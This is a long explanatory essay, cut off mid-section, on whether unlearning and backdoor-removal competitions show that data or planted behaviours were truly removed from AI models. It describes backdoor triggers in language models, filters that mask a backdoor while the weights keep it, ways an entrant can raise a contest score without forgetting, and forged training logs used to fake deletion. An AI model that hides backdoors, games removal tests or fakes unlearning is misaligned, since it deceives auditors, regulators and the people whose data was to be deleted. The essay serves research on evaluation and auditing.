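# Whether public competitions can show that unwanted knowledge or behaviour has been removed from an AI model

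## What these competitions ask entrants to do

Unlearning and backdoor-removal competitions are public contests in which entrants take a trained AI model and try to remove the influence of certain people's photographs, the contents of a document, the ability to draw a particular object, or a harmful behaviour that somebody planted during training. The model should keep all its other abilities. The organisers score each attempt with a formula and rank the entrants by the result. In 2023 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted what the organisers believed was the first unlearning competition, and other conferences have since run their own.

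Data protection regulators have reason to follow the results of these competitions. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, gathered regulators and technical experts to discuss how far information can be removed from a language model that has learned it. Whether a contest score answers that question depends first on what the entrants had to do.

### Why people edit a model instead of retraining it

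A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Even a small language model has about a billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples. Each example slightly changes a great many weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so a given photograph or paragraph is not stored in any one place in the finished model. Deleting the file from the company's database does not change the model. Tracing how a chosen set of examples had shaped the weights, accurately and without excessive computation, was still an open problem when Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) wrote *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their report on the NeurIPS contest.

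The sure remedy is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the unwanted examples. This is expensive for a large model, and it would have to be repeated as new deletion requests arrived. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), who describe a contest for language models in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, call retraining after every request prohibitively expensive. The alternative is model editing, which means changing or removing particular knowledge or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The NeurIPS organisers rejected any method that took more than roughly a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

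People want material removed from models for several unrelated reasons. The website of the 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition at NeurIPS cites European and Canadian privacy laws that give individuals a "right to be forgotten". In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) explained that deleting data from a database may not satisfy such a right, because an outsider can sometimes work out from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. Copyright is another reason, since a language model may repeat passages of a protected text.

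Developers may also need to remove dangerous knowledge, which they may discover only after paying to train the model. The U&ME Workshop (2025), a recurring meeting on unlearning and model editing, lists newly found safety risks among the situations where people need to change a model but cannot afford to retrain it. Some organisations download models that somebody else trained and cannot check what went into them. They worry about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger.

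### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a company trains a model to guess people's ages from 10,000 face photographs, one per person, and forty of those people later ask the company to delete their data. Their forty photographs are called the forget set, and the other 9,960 are the retain set. Unlearning tries to edit the existing model to remove the influence of the forget set while keeping that of the retain set. The term is also used more loosely for trying to remove a chosen piece of knowledge.

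Utility is how well the edited model still does its ordinary work, here estimating ages, on both the retain set and faces that were not in its training data. Contests have to score utility because forgetting alone is easy. Adding enough random noise to the weights will stop the model from revealing anything about the forty people, but it will also make the model useless for everyone else. A contest score therefore normally combines utility with a measure of removal, which in unlearning is called forgetting quality.

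In another example, nobody has asked for deletion, but a supplier of photographs has stuck a small yellow dot on three hundred of them and labelled each one "over 60". The model learns to guess ages properly, but it also learns that a yellow dot means "over 60". This learned association is a backdoor, and the dot is its trigger. An ordinary test of utility will miss it because ordinary photographs have no yellow dots. To measure the backdoor, a tester adds the dot to new photographs and calculates the share that the model labels "over 60". This share is the attack success rate, and a good repair lowers it.

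The two jobs differ in what the person repairing the model knows. In the deletion example, the company can identify the forty photographs, but in the backdoor example it may not know that the dot exists. Entrants to unlearning contests, or the programs they write, likewise receive the forget set. Entrants to the Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), a backdoor contest at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had to work without the training data. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they also had no specific knowledge of the backdoor and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

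### How a contest runs

The organisers choose a model, decide what entrants should remove from it and write the scoring program. They usually publish a starting kit with sample material and a baseline, an existing method whose score entrants try to beat. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* supplied three backdoored models for each task, and its baseline averages their weights in the hope of weakening any flaw found in only one model. In the challenge's final results (2026), that baseline scored 81.15 out of 100, and six of the nine ranked entries did better.

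Entrants then submit attempts, often several a day for weeks, and watch their scores on a public leaderboard. The final ranking should come from a private leaderboard, which the organisers compute on material that entrants have not yet been scored on. For example, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), an older contest on detecting backdoors, allowed five submissions a day in its first phase, and its page stated that this phase's leaderboard "does not determine the final ranking".

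What entrants hand in varies more than a newcomer might expect, and it limits what the organisers can check.

Entrants at NeurIPS and SemEval (a yearly series of contests on language processing) submitted code. The organisers ran it on their own computers, with their own forget set, and scored the resulting model. Ramakrishna and colleagues explain that asking for finished weights instead would have meant releasing the private forget and retain sets, because an unlearning method needs access to the data it is removing. An entrant could then have scored highly by retraining the model on the retain set alone, which the contest was meant to avoid.

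Submitting code also causes problems. Several SemEval teams had no machine with multiple graphics processors to test on, and the organisers had to modify almost all the submitted files by hand. One team, Atyaephyra, lost its chance on the larger of two models because a bug made its program stop early. After a correction, it came third on the smaller model.

The Genμ Challenge, part of the U&ME workshop at the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, asked entrants to remove a list of visual concepts from the public image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 and submit the edited model's weights. Under the rules in the Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*, entrants first ran the organisers' scoring script themselves and uploaded the scores to Kaggle, a website that hosts data contests. They later uploaded the edited models for an offline review. After glitches on Kaggle, the organisers decided to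 consider only the models. This probably improved the contest, because self-computed scores are weak evidence and anyone who has the weights can try prompts that the entrant did not expect.

Anti-BAD ranked entrants on the outputs they submitted. Entrants received the backdoored models and a set of test inputs, and sent back predicted labels or generated text, which the organisers could score without running a repaired model. The organisers also provided for checking the results. Teams could add code that reproduced them within 24 hours on a single processor, and the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* require the top three to hand over their code and a report on their method. The ranking itself still rests on the submitted answers, which entrants could correct without changing the model's weights.

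### The contests from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Contest and host | What entrants had to remove | What they handed in | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Machine Unlearning Competition, NeurIPS, on Kaggle | Influence of some people's photographs on an age predictor | Code | 1,121 |
| 2025 | SemEval-2025 Task 4 | Short stories, invented biographies with personal data, real biographies | Code | 24 |
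| 2025 | Genμ Challenge, U&ME workshop at ICCV | Visual concepts in an image generator | Self-computed scores, then weights | No count given |
| 2025–26 | Anti-BAD Challenge, SaTML | Backdoors in language models | Outputs, with code as a check | 9 ranked entries |
| 2026 | U&ME workshop at ECCV | No task described | – | – |

The team counts are approximate. Triantafillou and colleagues give 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions in one place and "nearly 1,200" teams in another. In the published version of the SemEval report, Ramakrishna and colleagues count 26 teams in the abstract and 24 in the text. Anti-BAD's nine final entries may come from eight teams, because the table for its development phase lists the entrant chrisbot77 under a team called DCL, while the final table ranks chrisbot77 and DCL separately. Even so, the number of entrants differs between competitions by a factor of about a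 hundred. First place among nine is weaker evidence of an excellent method than first place among a thousand, although a win in a large field is also more likely to be partly due to luck.

For the SemEval task, the organisers further trained two open language models, of one and seven billion weights, until they had memorised 1,387 documents. Entrants had to make the models forget 697 of these and retain the other 690. Some documents were short stories written by another language model, some were biographies of invented people with telephone numbers and home addresses, and the rest were real biographies from Wikipedia. The invented material is useful because the models could not have learned it from any other source. If a model can still recount the plot of a Harry Potter book after unlearning the book, it may have learned the plot from an encyclopaedia article or a social media post, so the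 test cannot show whether the method failed or the forget set left out other sources.

Genμ entrants could remove single concepts from separate copies of the model, several concepts at once, or one after another as requests came in. *Join us for the Genμ Challenge on Generative Machine Unlearning* (Vatsa, 2025) gives a particular object, identity or style as examples of concepts to remove. The organisers also wanted the model to keep related concepts, so that if it could no longer draw a golden retriever, it would still draw other breeds of dog. The removed concept also had to stay inaccessible under prompts designed to bring it back. On paper, this is the most demanding task of the four competitions. It has also produced the least public evidence about entrants. The abstract of *Genμ* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) reports baselines that the organisers set up and mentions no entrant's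 result.

It is less clear what its successor will ask entrants to do. The programme for ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference, lists *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* for September but gives no task. In *Paper at COLM 2026 & organizing the 3rd U&Me workshop at ECCV'26!*, Masi (2026), one of the organisers, describes the event as a workshop for research papers and does not mention a contest. NeurIPS (2026) announced sixteen competitions for the year, none with unlearning, model editing or backdoor removal in its title.

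### Privacy aims and safety aims

The NeurIPS contest was about privacy, and the scenario was a group of people withdrawing their photographs. SemEval covered both privacy and copyright, using the invented biographies to represent private information and the stories to represent copyrighted work. Thakral and colleagues name privacy, copyright and ethical use as the motives for Genμ. Anti-BAD was about safety. Its organisers wanted people to be able to use a downloaded model without fear of what somebody had hidden in it.

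An earlier contest, the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022, had the same aim for neural networks in general ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). It took place before any public contest on unlearning. *A Competition to Strengthen AI Security* (IEEE Computer Society, 2023) reports that the competition drew 1,706 valid submissions from 44 teams.

What counts as failure depends on the aim. If the aim is privacy, forgetting fails when any trace shows that a person's photograph was once in the training data. A correct guess of that person's age doesn't by itself show failure, since an age predictor also guesses strangers' ages correctly. If the aim is to remove a backdoor, the behaviour itself is the harm, so the repair fails if a yellow dot still makes the model predict "over 60", regardless of what traces of the training data remain.

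None of these contests asked entrants to correct facts in a model, such as updating who holds an office. Researchers compare methods for this on benchmarks, which are fixed tests that anyone can run at any time. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example. The contests also didn't score the removal of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and this omission matters more for safety. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that a later contest might remove a whole class of capabilities, but their example is coding in a specific language.

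The nearest thing was a 2024 contest at NLPCC, a conference on language processing, described in zjunlp's *Shared Task 10* (2024). Entrants had to make LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, respond safely to malicious requests. They could edit its weights, and one of the organisers' baselines did so using a single example, raising the share of safe responses to unfamiliar attack prompts from 47% to 86%. But entrants could also put a filter in front of the model or add a warning to the prompt, and the score counted safe responses regardless of method. A model behind a good filter could therefore score very well with all its hazardous knowledge still in the weights.

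## What would count as real removal

Some people would call a model fixed once a good filter stands in front of it, and others would say that the filter removed nothing. They are applying different standards of removal, and at least three are in use:

- The reference standard: nobody can tell the edited model from a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from the start without the forget set.
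- The output standard: the edited model no longer produces the unwanted output.
- The recovery standard: nobody can bring the knowledge or behaviour back at or below a stated cost.

### The reference standard

If the forty people in the age-guessing example had never supplied their photographs, the company would have trained its model on the other 9,960. That model cannot contain any influence from the forty, so it is a natural comparison for an edited model. But training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same photographs end with different weights. A single edited model would therefore differ from a single retrained one even if the editing were perfect. For this reason, the definition compares the whole range of models that editing can produce with the whole range that retraining can produce.

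Researchers adapted it from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, S the forget set and D∖S the retain set. Let U be the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model A(D) and may use S and D. For any set R of possible models, write p(R) for the chance that retraining, A(D∖S), produces a model in R, and q(R) for the chance that editing, U(A(D), S, D), does so. Then U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, whatever R is,

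p(R) ≤ e^ε · q(R) + δ, and

q(R) ≤ e^ε · p(R) + δ.

For any property a model might have, such as guessing the right age for photograph 17, the chance that a retrained model has it is at most e^ε times the chance that an edited model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two chances are equal for every property, and the unlearning is exact.

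If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a property found in 10% of retrained models must appear in 6% to 16.5% of edited models. Someone given a model that is equally likely to be retrained or edited can guess which it is with at most 62% accuracy. With ε at 3, that limit rises to 95%, and the guarantee is weak.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual version of this definition, which has to hold for any dataset and any forget set. The 2023 NeurIPS contest used a weaker version. Its organisers fixed both the dataset and the forget set and did not consider worst cases of either (NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition*, 2023). A method could therefore pass for one group of people and fail for the next group that asks to be forgotten. The contest's photographs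 fell into ten age groups, but the forget set behind the public leaderboard came from only two of them, and mostly from one, so success on it is weak evidence about forgetting people in the other eight.

The organisers also point out that a model satisfies the definition without any editing if the developer trained it under a form of differential privacy that covers groups as large as the forget set. This is reasonable because no group of that size had much influence on the model, so there was little to remove.

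The definition is stronger because it concerns weights rather than outputs. For a closely related definition, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proved in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that nothing an attacker computes from the weights can separate the two kinds of model better than the weights themselves do. So if the weights match closely enough, the guarantee extends to every prompt and every later attempt at recovery. The contest organisers estimated ε from the models' outputs on the forget set, which was far more practical but does not give the same guarantee.

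Somebody also has to decide which examples to leave out when training the reference model. Suppose the company finds only fifty of the three hundred photographs with yellow dots. A model retrained without those fifty is still trained on the other 250 and probably still learns the backdoor. An edited model could match this reference perfectly and still have the backdoor. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues therefore want the reference for unwanted behaviours to be trained without any examples of the behaviour, including those that nobody has found. They cite experiments in which methods built to remove known examples failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

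They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this harder task and call the removal of particular examples "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse. They would keep "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data and use words such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. More importantly, both papers agree that a claim of removal means little until the person making it names the reference.

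### The output standard

To apply the output standard, a tester chooses a set of prompts, a rule for deciding which answers are unwanted, and the largest acceptable share of unwanted answers. The attack success rate is one such measure. The test takes little compute because it needs no retrained model, and for many purposes it measures what people care about. Yoon and colleagues accept that such a test is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what a model produces.

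However, the result depends heavily on what the tester decides the model must forget. If a model has to forget how to make a bomb, should it withhold only step-by-step instructions, or the relevant chemistry as well? If it has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Yoon and colleagues use these examples to argue that the scope of such requests is a policy decision, which the training data cannot settle. In a contest, the organisers make that decision when they write the test prompts, perhaps without noticing, and a pass applies only to prompts like theirs.

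### The recovery standard

A claim that nobody can recover the removed knowledge or behaviour is incomplete without a description of the attacker. The tester has to say whether the attacker can only send prompts or also has the weights, how many prompts or training examples the attacker may use, and what counts as success. "A user with a hundred prompts will fail" is a much weaker claim than "a laboratory with the weights and a thousand training examples will fail".

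With enough effort, anyone who has a model's weights can teach it something it never knew. Testers who try to recover removed knowledge should therefore make the same attempt on a reference model retrained without that knowledge. Golatkar and colleagues used an early version of this test, counting how many passes through the forgotten images a network needed to relearn them. If an edited model needs one pass and the reference needs ten, the editing probably left some of the knowledge in place.

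### Where the standards disagree

| Case | Matches the reference? | Stops the unwanted output? | Resists recovery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses every question on a topic | No | Yes | Unknown without a test |
| A retrained reference infers the removed fact from other data | Yes, by definition | No | No, but recovery is no easier than from any other reference |
| The model is abnormally unsure about forgotten items | No | Yes | Unknown without a test |
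| A filter strips the trigger before a backdoored model sees it | No | Yes, while the filter works | No, if the attacker can avoid the filter |

A model that had never read one of SemEval's invented biographies might well make up a telephone number when asked for that person's. A model that declines every question about the person behaves differently, and its refusals also suggest that somebody wanted the person removed. A company may still prefer a refusal to an invented number. Yoon and colleagues do not object to that preference, but they say it is a decision about how the product should behave and does not show that the data's influence has gone.

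In their more troubling example, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to remove them. An edited model that refuses to solve those particular problems gets a perfect score on a test that covers only them, but it may keep the general mathematical ability it gained from the stolen solutions. The reference standard requires removing that ability too, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. This is uncomfortable because it can require an editor to make the model worse at mathematics.

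The second row of the table is a problem for anyone who treats retraining as perfect removal, because a retrained model can still classify most of the removed examples correctly. Golatkar and colleagues retrained image classifiers without a hundred pictures from one class. The new networks got only 15.3% of the missing pictures wrong on a set of celebrity faces, and 19.3% on a standard set of small photographs, because they had learned from similar pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues found that retrained models in the NeurIPS contest still put 85.6% of the forget-set faces in the right age group, so an entrant who reduced that figure to zero would have moved away from the retrained models used as the reference.

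*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters outside classifiers. If a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people, a user who types in the person's address and a few other details may still get a correct guess about their health. Facts that the model holds only weakly can also support such inferences, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that tests that ignore these facts can greatly overstate how much a model has forgotten.

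Bogen and colleagues conclude that deleting data and controlling outputs are separate goals, and that neither can substitute for the other. In their example, a developer who wants to stop an image generator from producing Spiderman could remove every copyrighted picture of him and still miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but it would delete far more than anybody wanted. An output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole still contains the knowledge even if the image generator doesn't.

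Retraining can also fail to protect the people whose data remains in the training set. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies allows an attacker who controls a small number of participants to reconstruct essentially all the training data.

A model that is abnormally unsure about the forgotten images fails for a different reason. Golatkar and colleagues tested a method that gives those images random labels and trains the network on them. Afterwards the network was about as unsure about the images as if it were guessing, while a network that had never seen them would be less unsure. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, a 2023 paper,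 repeats an example of a model that labels a Boeing aircraft a mushroom but recognises other aircraft. Anyone with a photograph of one of the forty people could spot a similar oddity and work out that the person had asked for deletion.

If outsiders can learn that a model once had certain information, that is a serious failure for privacy, but it hardly matters for dangerous knowledge. A membership inference attack can also wrongly suggest that dangerous knowledge is gone. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues note that such an attack may find no trace of the examples in the forget set while the model keeps the same knowledge from other examples.

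Whether a filter counts as removal depends on what the user receives. A program could find yellow dots and paint over them before the photograph reaches the age model. If it catches every dot, every dotted face gets a sensible age and the attack success rate is zero, but the model's weights are unchanged. A company that runs the model on its own servers might reasonably be satisfied with that, but anyone who downloads only the weights still gets the backdoor. Bogen and colleagues think such filters arguably have nothing to do with unlearning. A tester who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether a filter is there.

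### Why the procedure matters as well as the result

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an inspector cannot tell from a finished model's weights whether it could have come from training without the forget set, because the same weights can come from different data. The reference standard seems to call for this kind of inspection.

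The argument depends on how training works. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out the average change to the weights that would reduce the errors on them, and adjusts the weights by that amount. Two quite different batches can produce almost the same adjustment. A dishonest company that kept a log of its training could edit the log, replacing every batch that contains a withdrawn photograph with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same step. The altered log would show a route to the existing weights that never uses the photograph. If unlearning is defined only by the final weights, the company has already unlearned the photograph and need not change the model.

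Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so the most a company can usefully claim is that it ran a particular algorithm in a way outsiders can audit. The (ε, δ) definition partly fits this view, since it compares two procedures over many possible runs. But someone who receives one finished model still can't tell from its weights whether the definition was met.

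Later work suggests the fraud is harder than it first seemed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, recomputed training steps and measured the small differences that ordinary hardware and software cause. The substituted batches from existing attacks left errors often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so an inspector who reran the steps would notice. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible examples can imitate a given step. A forger would probably need strange-looking data, which statistical tests could detect.

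These replies are convincing about the fraud, but they do not refute the original point, because in both cases the inspector needs the training log as well as the model. This is a reason to prefer contests that collect code, as NeurIPS and SemEval did, because their organisers can see the procedure as well as its result. Organisers who receive only weights or answers have to rely on the entrant's account of how they were made.

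### What a winning score would have to show

Suppose that a method wins one of these contests, and somebody concludes that it really removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour, and does so better than its rivals. The argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The entrant earned the score on material that they could not tune the method to.
2. The score tracks removal, by the standard that suits the contest's aim.
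3. The ranking holds elsewhere, on other data, other models and other forget sets.
4. The removal survives attempts at recovery.

If entrants could tune their methods to the test material, a high score may show only that the winning method fits that material. The NeurIPS organisers therefore prepared a second split of the photographs for the final ranking. But a new split of the same collection can't show that a method works on a different collection, and the organisers declined to guarantee that their results would indicate how well the methods unlearn in other settings.

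A method can also do well on hidden material, and on every new dataset, without removing anything. If the score counts refusals as forgetting, the method that refuses most reliably will win, and adding more test data won't correct the error.

The premise about recovery needs separate evidence, because two models can give the same answers to the test questions and differ in how easily somebody can bring the old knowledge back. A score that measured how closely the edited weights match those of retrained models would already cover recovery. The NeurIPS score came closest to this, but it compared outputs.

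Strong support for one premise cannot make up for a lack of support for another. Moderate doubts also add up. A reader who gives each of the four premises an independent 80% chance of being true should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

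## How the first NeurIPS contest turned forgetting into a score

Whether a contest score reflects removal depends on how the organisers calculate it. The 2023 NeurIPS contest is the best one to examine in detail because its organisers started from the reference standard and tried to turn it into a score they could compute for every submission. They published most of the method before the contest opened and re-examined the leading entries afterwards.

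*Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides on the contest by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, describes two "nightmare scenarios". In one, the problem is so hard that nobody beats the baseline. In the other, entrants find a "backdoor" in the evaluation and win without really unlearning anything. The first did not happen, since 40% of the leaderboard scored above the baseline. Whether anybody did well without unlearning is harder to say, and the answer depends on the details of the scoring.

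### The models behind a score

The organisers used CASIA-SURF, a set of about 30,000 face photographs labelled by age group. They trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image-recognition network, for 30 epochs, or passes through the training photographs. This original model put 98.98% of its training photographs and 96.43% of unseen test photographs in the right age group. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, or nearly 500 photographs. All photographs of the same person went into the same set, so nobody who had asked to be forgotten still had pictures in the retain set.

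An entrant's program edited the original model. To score the program, the organisers ran it 512 times, always from the same original model. They also trained 512 models from scratch on the retain set alone, each from a different random start. They needed this many because the reference standard compares two ranges of models, and a single model gives little information about the range it comes from.

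All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, which allows about 56 seconds per run. NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, the organisers' document on the metric, sets the limit at about 20% of the time needed for retraining, while the slides give 10%. The limit was pass or fail, so a method that took five seconds got no extra credit for speed, and entrants had good reason to use all the available time for more training.

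### Telling edited models from retrained ones

The organisers tested each photograph in the forget set separately. Each of the 1,024 models gave a probability for every age group, and the organisers kept only p, the probability of the correct group. They then converted p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 1. A p of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. This left 512 numbers from edited models and 512 from retrained ones for each photograph.

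If the editing worked perfectly, the two groups of numbers should look alike. The organisers checked this by trying to tell the groups apart with simple rules, which they call attacks. A single-threshold rule picks a cut-off and assigns every number above it to the group with the higher median. A double-threshold rule picks two cut-offs and assigns every number between them to the group whose numbers are less spread out.

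Double thresholds matter because two groups can be centred on the same value but spread differently. If the edited models' numbers all lie between 2 and 3 while the retrained models' numbers range from 0 to 5, no single cut-off separates the groups well. A rule that labels everything between 2 and 3 "edited" will still be right most of the time. Triantafillou and colleagues found patterns like this among the leading entries.

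A rule can make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of edited models that it labels "retrained", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "edited". From these, and the small allowance δ in the definition of unlearning, the organisers calculated

ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

Suppose a rule has an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, and δ is close to zero. The two fractions are 0.90/0.30 = 3 and 0.70/0.10 = 7, so ε is the larger of ln 3 and ln 7, which is about 1.95.

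The formula follows from the definition. When δ is zero, the definition allows a property to be at most e^ε times as common among retrained models as among edited ones. This rule labels 70% of retrained models "retrained" but only 10% of edited ones, a ratio of seven, so ε must be at least ln 7. Another rule might give a larger ratio, so the organisers tried many cut-offs and kept the largest ε for each photograph. A low ε still means only that none of these rules worked well, and some other test might separate the two groups easily.

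If a rule makes no mistakes, the organisers set ε to infinity. With 512 models in each group, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512. If both error rates are 1/512, ε is about 6.2, and the organisers' scale stops at 6.5.

### From ε to a final score

The organisers divided the scale into 13 bins, each 0.5 wide, with each bin worth half as many points as the one before. Their descriptions are inconsistent about where the halving starts.

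| ε for the photograph | Points in the 2023 metric document | Points by the formula printed in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Triantafillou and colleagues give the points as 2/2ⁿ, where n is ε/0.5 rounded down, so an ε of 1.95 gives n = 3 and earns 0.25 points. But the accompanying text numbers the bins from 1, as the 2023 document does, which puts 1.95 in the fourth bin, worth 0.125. *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition*, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, refers readers to the 2023 document for a detailed description of the metric, so 0.125 is the better reading, and the figures below follow it. The other convention would double every score and leave the rankings unchanged.

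Forgetting quality, F, is the average number of points over the whole forget set. The final score adjusts it for utility:

score = F × (edited retain accuracy / retrained retain accuracy) × (edited test accuracy / retrained test accuracy).

If every photograph were like the worked example, F would be 0.125. Suppose also that the retrained models average 99% accuracy on the retain set and 96% on the test set, and the edited models 95% and 92%. The two ratios are each about 0.96, and the final score is about 0.115.

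Ahn, Lee and colleagues, whose team came eighth out of more than a thousand, report a score of about 0.046 for the baseline, which just trains the original model a little further on the retain set. Their own best result was 0.102, about twice the baseline but slightly below the score of the invented entry above, where a simple cut-off rule tells edited models from retrained ones 80% of the time for every photograph. A perfect entry would score about 1.

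### Choices that could flatter an entry

Averaging the points hides the people for whom removal failed. In a forget set of 100 photographs, each of a different person, one method might get ε below 0.5 for twenty, while a simple rule perfectly separates edited from retrained models for the other eighty. Its F would be at least 0.20. Another method that gets an ε of 1.6 for all 100 would have an F of 0.125. The first method would score higher despite failing for eighty people.

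The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would not distinguish between methods, many of which look similar in the worst case. That concern is fair if the aim is to rank entries, but each person in the forget set has a separate claim to be forgotten. Triantafillou and colleagues also found that ε varied widely between photographs, and that some came close to the maximum under all twelve methods they compared.

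The halving of points makes this worse. Lowering a photograph's ε from 6 to 4 adds less than 0.004 points, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds half a point. Ahn's team had very few photographs with ε above 4, unlike other leading entries, but got almost no credit for it.

The organisers also discarded any rule for which exactly one of the two error rates was zero. For example, a rule might never label an edited model "retrained" and mislabel only 112 of the 512 retrained models. The formula would then divide by zero, even though the result looks like strong evidence against the entry. The organisers assumed that such zeros occurred by chance because each group had only 512 models.

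The loss is usually small. If the organisers move the cut-off until one edited model falls on the wrong side, the FPR becomes 1/512 and ε is ln 400, or about 6. The exception would be a method with so little randomness that all 512 edited models give the same number. Any pair of cut-offs around that number would have every edited model between them, so one error rate would always be zero. The organisers would then discard the rule unless the cut-offs were close enough together to exclude every retrained model, so in theory an obvious difference between edited and retrained models could go unpenalised.

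At least one team concluded that too little randomness lowered its score. Ahn and colleagues scored 0.0617 when they reset randomly chosen layers of the network. When they chose what to reset using a standard estimate of which weights matter most, they scored 0.0486, slightly below the 0.0496 they got from further training alone in the same set of experiments. Their explanation is that the targeted method picks the same weights every time, so its 512 models vary too little to resemble 512 retrained ones. Resetting the most important weights may also do more damage.

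Randomness can be legitimate, since differential privacy depends on noise to hide a person's influence. But entrants needed it partly because the organisers took a shortcut. To save computation, they ran each method from a single original model, while every retrained model had its own random start. With 512 different original models, even a method with no randomness would have produced varied results. With only one, an entrant could raise its score by adding variation between runs that didn't make any single edited model forget better. The shortcut could also lower a good method's score, and the organisers later found that it had understated the forgetting quality of Fanchuan, the winning entry.

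The test also reduces each model, a ResNet-18 with about eleven million weights, to one number per photograph. Comparing whole sets of weights would have been far harder, and the organisers cite earlier research in which access to the weights did not always make such attacks stronger. However, *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) warns that tests based on outputs often miss information left in a network's intermediate layers. An entry that mainly changed how the last layer turns this information into an answer could therefore score well even though the information was still there.

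The comparison with retrained models can also be unfair to honest entries. According to Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, two models trained without the forget set can still differ, for example because of different batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step). A test that rejects any difference would then fail a model that never saw the data. Ribero proposes testing instead whether the edited model is closer to the retrained models or to the original. The NeurIPS organisers graded entries by how closely they matched models retrained with one particular recipe, so an entrant could earn points for imitating the recipe as well as for forgetting.

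### How the leading methods worked

Most of the leading methods first damage the model to erase what it learned, then train it on the retain set to repair the damage. This second step also erases some of what the model learned from the forget set.

| Place | Entry | How it erases | How it repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fanchuan | Changes the outputs for the forget set directly | Trains on the retain set |
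| 2 | Kookmin | Resets 30% of the convolution weights | Trains on the retain set, mainly changing the reset weights |
| 3 | Seif | Adds random noise to the convolution weights | Trains on the retain set, favouring the commonest age group |
| 4 | Sebastian | Resets 99% of the weights | Trains on the retain set, keeping the model about as unsure as before |
| 5 | toshi_k & marvelworld | Transposes the convolution filters in about half the runs | Retrains; the other runs use invented labels |
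| 6 | Amnesiacs | Resets the first and last layers | Copies the original model's outputs, then trains on the retain set |
| 7 | Sun | Resets the last layer and adds noise to random layers | Trains on the retain set |
| 8 | Forget (Ahn's team) | Resets random layers, several times over | Copies the original model's outputs on the retain set |

(Convolution weights belong to the layers that detect visual patterns such as edges. They make up most of a ResNet-18.)

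Fanchuan starts with one pass through the forget set, moving the model's predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. This alone would risk the Streisand effect, so the method then runs eight rounds of further training. Each round pushes the model's outputs for the forget set away from its outputs for retained photographs, then trains normally on the retain set. The normal training has to bring the outputs for the forgotten faces back to something like those of a retrained model. The entrant fitted in eight rounds instead of six by processing about four times as many photographs in each step.

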